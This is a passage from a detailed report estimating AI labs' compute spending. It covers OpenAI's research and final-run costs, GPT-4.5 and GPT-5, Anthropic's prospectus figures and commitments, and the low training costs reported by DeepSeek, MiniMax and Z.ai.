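Final runs thus took 9.6% of research compute spending, and Denain and Wu found that they also took a minority at MiniMax and Z.ai. The $4.5 billion is what remains after subtracting the other figures, so it is affected by errors in any of them. It also includes any work on models that OpenAI released after March 2025.

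The audited accounts, which became public later, can be used to check this breakdown. Subtracting $5 billion from the $7.81 billion research line leaves $2.8 billion for pay, shares, data and everything else, which is plausible. If OpenAI had spread the research compute over four years instead of two, its true cost would have been $4 billion and the total $7 billion. American accounting rules generally require companies to expense research costs as they arise, so the audited line should include the full $7 billion, leaving only $0.8 billion for everything else, which seems too little. With no adjustment, research compute would be $4 billion and the final runs' share 12%.

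The documents' inference figure of $1.8 billion is also consistent with the audited accounts, because it fits within the $2.65 billion cost of revenue. It excludes computing that OpenAI did not pay for, which Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

The Information had earlier estimated OpenAI's 2024 inference spending at $4 billion (quoted in Willison 2024). Its source said that OpenAI rented the equivalent of 350,000 A100s from Microsoft and used about 290,000 of them to run ChatGPT, which would have left less than a fifth for research. But $4 billion is more than OpenAI's audited cost of revenue and its entire sales and marketing budget combined, so the estimate was probably too high.

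The total of $6.8 billion may also be somewhat too high. At market prices, it would have been enough to rent the equivalent of about 506,000 H100s by the end of 2024, while OpenAI's stated power capacity implies 384,000. But the two estimates' ranges overlap, and OpenAI may have paid more per hour than Epoch AI assumed.

### The $400 million estimate for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and did not disclose its training compute. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP used in training, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of GPUs by the length of the run and an hourly rental price per GPU. It believes the run lasted from about May to September 2024 and took place at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, which it examined in satellite images.

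For each input, Epoch AI chose a low value, with a 10% chance that the truth is lower, and a high value, with a 10% chance that it is higher. The middle column below is the geometric mean of the two.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run in days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Resulting cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

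The outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty, since the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent, there is about an 80% chance that the true cost was between $200 million and $750 million. Final runs would then account for between 6% and 17% of the $5 billion. Even at $1.19 billion, their share would be only about a quarter, so the finding that most research compute went to work other than final runs doesn't depend on a precise estimate for GPT-4.5.

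The other models matter less, although some of their estimates have wider ranges. Epoch AI estimates that training Sora Turbo, a video generator, took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed and rented at $2 an hour each, that would cost between $1.4 million and $140 million.

The $400 million is a rental cost, so the fair comparison is with the $69 million that GPT-4's final run would have cost at the price Microsoft charged OpenAI. If the GPUs ran at 40% of peak throughput, the middle estimate of 185 million GPU-hours would provide about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 12 times as much as GPT-4 used. Buying 63,000 H100s at $35,000 each would have cost Microsoft $2.2 billion.

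### Why GPT-5 took less compute to train

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than the one before, with an increase of about 100 times for each full version number.

Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In post-training, developers refine the model's behaviour with smaller sets of examples and exercises. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then developers found ways to improve a model's reasoning through much more post-training, and tripling the small amount of compute used for post-training became at least as useful as tripling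 the large amount used for pre-training.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with hypothetical round numbers. A developer using the old methods might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get similar performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, about a ninth of the total cost. These figures are not estimates for the two models, and $200 million is half of Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4.5.

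OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But a larger model needs more time and compute for each exercise, and developers have to repeat the experiments that show which exercises work. Good exercises also take time to design. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

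A smaller model also costs OpenAI less to run for its users. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to produce a smaller one. But OpenAI had a strong reason to want lower running costs. Its inference costs quadrupled in 2025, and it had to buy expensive extra capacity at short notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

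Total research spending rose because the savings applied only to the final run. The new methods required more experiments, and OpenAI was also working on other models. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited a projection of about $9 billion for research compute that year, up from $5 billion in 2024. Microsoft's part of the audited research line alone was $10.6 billion. Even if GPT-5's final run cost $100 million, it was under 1% of that $10.6 billion. OpenAI's spending roughly doubled, although the cost of its flagship model alone would suggest a decline.

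The comparison of the two models is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either. It also depends on what counts as training. If a developer uses a large model to generate training text for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably counts toward the smaller one's total. The reduction in compute was also unlikely to last. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months and at that rate would soon be comparable to pre-training compute, so Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

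### The $1.4 trillion of commitments

Smith reports that by November 2025, OpenAI had announced up to $1.4 trillion of computing deals over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, more than ten times what OpenAI spent on all its computing in 2025. Babu and Rooprai report in Reuters that Altman linked the sum to 30 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

The $1.4 trillion is $47 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt for building and equipping a data centre. It therefore looks more like the cost of building 30 gigawatts of data centres than the total OpenAI will pay. Other companies will pay much of that cost upfront and recover it through rent.

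PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) lists the obligations by supplier as of April 2026.

| Supplier | Obligation |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | $350 billion |
| Oracle | $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion |
| Nvidia | $100 billion |
| AMD | $90 billion |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion |

The amounts add up to $1.25 trillion, but this total counts some chips twice if they go into data centres that OpenAI rents. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing, while Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supply chips. The Nvidia deal is also partly circular. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Warren describes an agreement to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing, funded largely by Nvidia's promise to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages.

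OpenAI's financial statements suggest that many of the obligations were not yet binding, although PitchBook treats them as fixed. The statements showed about $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March 2026, mostly for computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, which cites The Information. OpenAI had no debt, and its capital expenditure for the quarter was $46 million. The Decoder had earlier cited The Information for the same $665 billion, but as OpenAI's forecast of what it would spend on training and running models through 2030. Because a forecast is not a signed contract, the matching numbers may mean that one of the two reports mislabelled the figure.

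The Oracle contract requires OpenAI to pay $60 billion a year from 2027, over three times what it paid for all its computing in 2025. Little of this commitment appears in the 2025 accounts, because OpenAI records the expense only as it receives the service.

OpenAI's forecasts are closer to actual spending than its commitments are, but they change quickly. The Decoder reports that in early 2026 the company expected to spend $32 billion on training that year and about $65 billion in 2027. Adding Sacra's projection of $14.1 billion for inference brings the 2026 total to $46 billion, near the $50 billion in Brockman's testimony. By early 2026, OpenAI expected to use up $25 billion of cash that year, up from the forecast of about $8 billion it had made a year earlier.

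## Anthropic: from first funding to a public filing

Like OpenAI, Anthropic rents nearly all its machines, so its accounts also record the cost of computing at roughly the time it is used. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded the lab in 2021 with other researchers who had left OpenAI. Its first funding round raised $124 million that May, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. That would have rented the computing for GPT-3's final training run at least ten times, but for GPT-4's less than twice, even at the price Microsoft charged OpenAI. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, a rate at which $124 million would have lasted about six days.

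The 2025 figure comes from the company's share prospectus. Reuters described a confidential draft in September 2026, and Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Investors that were also suppliers

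Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected training runs to reach a billion dollars or more. The company raised much of its early money from companies that also sold it computing power. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes this figure from Amazon's quarterly report.

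Anthropic used Amazon's loan to rent machines from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, and the rent returned to Amazon as revenue. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had worked in much the same way. If the discount that FTC staff found in such deals was large, Anthropic's recorded expense understates what another customer would have paid for the same computing.

Amazon's $8.0 billion investment equals about four-fifths of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for 2024 and 2025 combined. Amazon didn't necessarily cover that share, because Anthropic also had money from Google, from customers paying for its AI model, Claude, and from a $13 billion round led by investment firms in September 2025. Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. Amazon's money probably mattered most before the September round.

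Google invested in Anthropic and rented it TPUs while competing with it through Gemini. OpenAI's early contract had given Microsoft exclusive cloud rights, but Anthropic had two suppliers, and each also sold Claude to its own cloud customers. Sales through cloud marketplaces grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Because money moved in both directions, the size of an investment is a poor measure of how much the investor subsidised training. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its interests.

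Later agreements linked funding more closely to computing. Amazon's filing describes a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing to Anthropic. By October 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion, and Google had an option to buy another $10 billion of shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the prospectus exhibits also let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and cap Amazon's stake at 12%.

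### The accounts for 2024 and 2025

Anthropic spent 58% of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on compute and infrastructure. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) puts the operating loss at $8.06 billion, up from $2.98 billion in 2024. That loss equals revenue of $4.59 billion minus the operating expenses, so the expenses must already include the cost of serving customers. The compute and infrastructure line therefore combines training and inference. Press accounts of the prospectus give it as a single sum, and Sacra cautions that it can't be used to calculate a gross margin because it covers more than serving customers.

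Both Dina and Almazora report that the 2025 expense was about three times the 2024 figure, which puts 2024 at roughly $2.4 billion. The half-year amounts below are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting them from Sacra's nine-month totals and from the full-year totals gives the quarterly amounts.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue |
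|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | about $0.4 billion | about $6 |
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.16 billion | $2.01 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion | $1.38 billion | $1.48 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.95 billion | $2.04 billion | $1.45 |
| All of 2025 | $7.33 billion | $4.59 billion | $1.60 |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.29 billion | $0.55 |

Anthropic spent almost as much in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024. By the fourth quarter it was spending at a rate of $11.8 billion a year, so the 2025 total understates the size of its operation by December.

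*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) draws on the prospectus to explain the fall in compute per dollar of revenue. Revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had committed to in advance, so the company was earning more from the same machines. This does not show that Anthropic was training less. It could have moved some machines from research to inference or kept them busier, and the totals would look the same either way.

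The 2025 accounts also show a net loss of about $42 billion. About $34 billion of that was an accounting charge for financing that could convert into shares, similar to the one in OpenAI's accounts, and was not spent on computing.

### How close the outside estimate came

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending before the prospectus existed, using the company's "optimistic" projections from December 2025, as reported by The Information. The projections included revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, which implies total expenses of $9.7 billion. They also included $4.1 billion for training models, which Epoch AI treated as research compute. For inference, Epoch AI used a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

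| 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Compute | $4.1 billion training + $2.7 billion inference = $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion |
| Everything else | $2.9 billion | $5.32 billion |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion |

The compute estimate was 7% too low. That is very close for second-hand figures that Epoch AI itself called somewhat speculative, especially since Anthropic's line item also includes "infrastructure", which may cover things Epoch AI did not try to count. But most of the year was over when the projections leaked. Anthropic had recorded $4.38 billion by the end of September, so the estimate implied $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. The actual figure was $2.95 billion, so the estimate for that quarter alone was 18% too low.

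The estimate for everything else was much less accurate, at little more than half the true amount. The most likely reason is the shares given to employees as pay. Companies often exclude these from the kind of loss that The Information reported, and Anthropic's adjusted results for 2026 exclude them. Epoch AI meant its totals to include such non-cash expenses, but the projections may have left them out.

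The prospectus figure supports the combined estimate of $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference, but it doesn't confirm the split. Errors in the two estimates could cancel out, and gross margin is as rough a guide to inference costs as OpenAI's cost of revenue. Research compute was $4.1 billion if the missing $0.5 billion all belongs to inference, and $4.6 billion if it all belongs to research. Both amounts are well below the $8 billion to $13 billion that OpenAI probably spent on research compute that year.

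The quarterly totals roughly show when spending on research compute rose. If inference cost 60% of revenue all year, research compute would have averaged about $0.8 billion a quarter in the first half of 2025 and reached $1.7 billion in the fourth quarter. That percentage surely changed during the year, but only a large change would offset the doubling.

This tested reporting on a company's internal numbers. It provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates that start from chip counts or FLOP, and Anthropic has published much less to check those against.

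### From $518 billion to $895 billion

In September 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over about a decade. Almazora lists the contracts.

| Partner | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | not given | Only after a default |
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
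| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Terms similar to Google's |
| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | through 2029 | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| AMD | over $20 billion | not given | not given |

None of the contracts with stated start dates begins before April 2026, so they add nothing to 2025 spending. The Google contract averages about $15 billion a year, twice Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for 2025. The four contracts that Anthropic can't easily exit total $414 billion, which matches the report that it must pay about 80% of the total regardless of how much compute it uses. Most of the xAI amount, which includes the rental of Colossus 1, is closer to an option than a firm commitment.

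Unlike ordinary cloud rental, the Broadcom leases involve a separate financing vehicle that bought Google chips and leases them back to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom, Google's partner in designing TPUs, guarantees $29 billion. Rijo describes $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent and carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. Left unpaid for five years, $42 billion would grow to about $65 billion, so some of what Anthropic eventually pays will cover interest rather than computing.

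By November the reported total had risen to $895.4 billion. Sacra takes this figure from an amendment filed on 2 November. The total covers purchase commitments and leases of all kinds, including short-term leases, leases that have not started and contracts signed after September. About half, $447.5 billion, is due before 2031, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The part due in the twelve months after September 2026 is $69.8 billion, nine and a half times the 2025 expense.

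The total for Anthropic's commitments depends heavily on which contracts it includes. The $518 billion figure covered six partners, while the $895 billion figure covered every purchase commitment and lease, so the difference between them does not represent two months of new deals. Google's minimum, which appears in both, rose only from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put commitments at roughly $800 billion in the October filing, while other press readings of the prospectus gave well under $600 billion.

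### Kaplan's statement on training compute

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a rare disclosure about Claude's training compute. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post mainly about pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as adding that many models "used considerably less", and cites a clarification that the 10²⁶ FLOP limit includes post-training.

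At 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. That is an upper limit for most of the 2026 models. Ten final runs of that size would cost $1.4 billion, or 7% of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic recorded for compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also uses Google and Amazon chips, which have different costs, but no plausible price would make these runs a large part of the total.

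Estimating cost from FLOP also requires guessing how the chips did the arithmetic. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of undisclosed models, revised a guess for Claude Opus 4.x in the same LessWrong thread. These models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token, and the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token applies only to those.

| Nesov's guess for Opus 4.x | Before the statement | After |
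|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Implied training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Size of cluster | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Rental cost at 40% of peak and $2 an hour | about $210 million | about $100 million |

Nesov's new guess lowers the FLOP count by three-quarters but the cost by only half, because it assumes 16-bit operations, which take an H100 about twice as long as 8-bit ones. Both columns are guesses, and the last row applies the utilisation and price used above to each. Even so, they show that a FLOP count without the number format can leave the cost uncertain by a factor of two.

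Other data in the post suggest a second way to overestimate. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The most likely explanation is that they shared most or all of their pre-training and differed in what came afterwards. If so, an analyst who assumed a full pre-training run for each release would count the same computation three times.

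A model's ability also doesn't reliably indicate how much compute was used to train it. On the same index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training loss and probably cost more to train.

Kaplan's statement is limited evidence. It covers "most" of the models released in 2026 and does not directly cover those from 2025. Nesov thinks the largest 2026 models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan was also arguing that training compute has become a poor measure of capability, and low figures support that argument. As with GPT-5, the totals may leave out compute that a larger model used to write training text.

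The statement doesn't lower the estimate of what Anthropic spent in 2025, because that estimate wasn't based on FLOP. At $2 an hour per chip, the $4.1 billion for training would rent about 234,000 H100s for a year, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two weeks. If Anthropic's 2025 models also each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly all its research compute went to something other than the final training runs of the models it released.

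## DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai: the low-cost cases

In December 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a language model called V3 and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. At the same hourly price, renting the hardware to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, would have cost about $62 million. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and American share prices fell sharply. The $5.576 million covers only the hardware rental for one final training run, and is probably accurate for that, but many people took it to be the price of a leading AI model.

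### How DeepSeek reached $5.6 million

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek estimated its training cost by multiplying the GPU-hours used in each stage by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. An H800 computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek later used the same method and price for R1.

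| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Both models | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and the run would have taken about 57 days. If each H800 cost $35,000 including its share of servers and networking, the same as the H100s in xAI's cluster, the hardware cost about $72 million to buy. Spreading that over four years and adding electricity gives an amortized cost of about $3 million for the run.

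The reported GPU-hours are consistent with the size of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the reported GPU-hours, each GPU would have had to average 343 trillion operations per second, about the same as the 342 trillion that Meta's GPUs averaged on Llama 3.1 405B. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is also close to the reported total. Outsiders can download V3 and count its parameters but can't verify how many tokens DeepSeek used. Twice as many tokens would have taken about twice as many GPU-hours.

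DeepSeek said its figure excludes "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a system to measure its contribution.) The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of training an earlier model in the R1 series, whose reasoning DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* challenged the low numbers, then added a note that its criticism was mostly of the public reaction, because DeepSeek had been explicit about what it left out.

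DeepSeek took longer to disclose R1's cost. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) noted that the original R1 paper did not mention compute, and argued that DeepSeek had left it out because the number would show it had more GPUs than its public story suggested. DeepSeek released the number that September in the supplement to a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to the supplement, 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and 80 hours to train R1. That is less than 12 days on a quarter of the GPUs that trained V3, so the disclosed runs did not need a larger cluster. DeepSeek gave no cost for its earlier tests of the method on a smaller model, which used A100s.

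The $294,000 total for R1 also caused confusion. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of making the model at $300,000, although the article added about $6 million for the base model. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* described the training as 80 hours on 512 chips, which would account for only $82,000 of that total.

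### What DeepSeek's whole cluster cost

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021 and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. Patel and colleagues estimated that by January 2025 the two companies shared about 50,000 H100-generation GPUs. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Electricity for 50,000 GPUs would cost about $35 million a year at American prices, so the operating figure presumably covers several years and many expenses other than electricity.

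These estimates are much less certain than the GPU-hours for V3. Patel and colleagues relied on SemiAnalysis' own model of chip supply and had no company accounts to check it against. They thought DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the other 30,000 GPUs were presumably H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and some of those may still have been on order. They said they were "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs. That figure doesn't depend on the H20s, since the 20,000 H800s and H100s would cost $700 million at $35,000 each.

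Even $500 million is about 90 times the published cost of V3, but that money bought machines that High-Flyer and DeepSeek used over several years for trading, research and serving users. Twenty thousand GPUs could have supplied all of V3's GPU-hours in six days.

Neither figure gives the research compute DeepSeek needed to develop V3 and R1. If their final runs took the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, that compute cost between $26 million and $61 million in total. Renting 20,000 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour would cost $350 million. That is a generous upper limit because High-Flyer used some of the GPUs. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Much of that range could be due to sources counting different costs.

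### What MiniMax and Z.ai reported

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their listing documents, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts, separate research compute from other costs. Epoch AI compiled the figures below from these documents.

| $ million | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
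| Research compute | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other expenses | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |

MiniMax and Z.ai each spent several times their revenue on research compute, their largest expense. MiniMax reported that its research and development expenses, mainly cloud services for training, rose from $10.6 million in 2022 to $189 million in 2024. Z.ai, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, reported in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* that its research and development expenses rose 45% to 3.18 billion yuan, or about $440 million. OpenAI's more than doubled that year.

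Denain and Wu estimated how much of the research compute went to final training runs by comparing twelve months of spending with the models each company released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, because release lags behind training. They estimated the rental cost of each final run from its FLOP, assuming that H800s ran at 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. They assumed a lower range of speeds for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because the model spends much of its time generating answers. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values for the uncertain inputs.

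For V3, this method predicts 2.6 million GPU-hours for pre-training, close to the 2.66 million that DeepSeek reported. This assumes 8-bit arithmetic and a utilisation of 23%, the middle of the range.

Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the estimate to 12.2%, but this is too low for MiniMax's other models because total spending still includes research on Hailuo.

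Both shares are probably too high, because the spending totals behind them conflict with Epoch AI's other figures. Denain and Wu used $141 million for MiniMax's research compute in the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch AI's breakdown lists $142 million for just the last nine of those months. MiniMax's research and development expenses in the first three months were about $50 million. If compute was 79% of these expenses, as it was in the next nine months, the full-year total was about $180 million and the final runs' share was 18%.

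For Z.ai, Denain and Wu used a total of $216 million for the year to June 2025. Subtracting the $183 million that Epoch AI's breakdown gives for the first half of 2025 leaves only $33 million for the second half of 2024. Z.ai's research and development expenses averaged about $150 million per half-year in 2024, so a total of around $300 million is more plausible. That would lower the final runs' share to about 9%.

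*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a cost of $530,000 for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model. Like the $294,000 figure, this excludes earlier training. It covers only reinforcement learning, which took three weeks on 512 H800s. MiniMax had first given the model further pre-training on 7.5 trillion tokens, which would have cost about $5 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation. The $530,000 is 0.4% of what the company spent on research compute in nine months.

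### Why these labs spent less

V3's final run was cheap mainly because the model does little arithmetic for each token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. Each GPU worked at about the same speed in both runs, and the two models were trained on similar amounts of text, so almost all of the elevenfold difference comes from V3 using 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion.

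DeepSeek achieved this with a mixture of experts. Many of the model's layers contain a large number of small networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An ordinary model with 37 billion parameters would have cost about as much to train but been much weaker. A smaller model and better algorithms therefore overlap as explanations for V3's cost. Other innovations had less effect on training cost. Multi-head latent attention, one of DeepSeek's best-known inventions, mainly saves memory when the model serves users.

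Part of the improvement reflected an industry-wide trend. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a model like GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, would have needed about 1/25 as much compute by December 2024. V3 used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4, though it was also a better model. DeepSeek looks much further ahead of the trend when compared with Llama, partly because Meta chose a design that needs more compute because it uses every parameter for every token.

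American export controls probably limited how much DeepSeek could spend, but they do not explain why V3 needed so few GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and blaming the ban on shipments of advanced chips instead. The controls also gave DeepSeek a reason to write software that reduced delays from the H800's slow connections by sending data while the chips were still calculating. But they came late enough for DeepSeek to build a large cluster. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the restrictions took effect. Money probably limited MiniMax and Z.ai more than it limited DeepSeek, since the two companies depended on outside investors to cover large losses.

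All three companies could also learn from the leaders by reading their papers, studying how their models behaved and training on the output of stronger models, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Patel and colleagues thought some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, although V3's web data would have included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the method worked well enough without such examples.

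### Whether followers can always spend less

The argument that followers can always spend less rests on the high cost of exploration. Suppose a leading lab spends $100 million of its research compute budget on final runs and $900 million on finding out what works. A rival that already knew the answers would need only the $100 million. If it waited a year and algorithms became four times more efficient, it would need only $25 million. On this view, most of a leader's spending goes to knowledge that competitors soon get for almost nothing.

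The best objection is that MiniMax and Z.ai did not skip exploration. A company that already knew what worked should have spent most of its research compute on final runs, but even on Denain and Wu's higher estimates, final runs took less than a quarter at both companies. MiniMax's share was the larger of the two, which fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

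Published work rarely contains everything a competitor needs. Copying it may reduce the number of failed experiments, but a lab still has to run experiments to find settings that suit its own data, chips and model size, and write software that keeps thousands of GPUs busy. Interconnects judged that only three to five other labs had done many of DeepSeek's optimisations well.

The followers spent far less in total. Even on the corrected figures, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent under $500 million on research compute in a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. But part of that gap comes from smaller budgets and less capable models, so it does not show how much a follower would save in producing the same model.

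DeepSeek also develops its own methods, which makes it a poor example of a pure follower. A DeepSeek team spent several months developing multi-head latent attention, and Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy the company's published improvements almost immediately. R1 did follow a leader, matching many of the results of OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek caught up this quickly partly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and still offered large gains for little compute. They expected catching up to take longer as labs learned to use the method at larger scale.

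## How fast spending grew, and what the money bought

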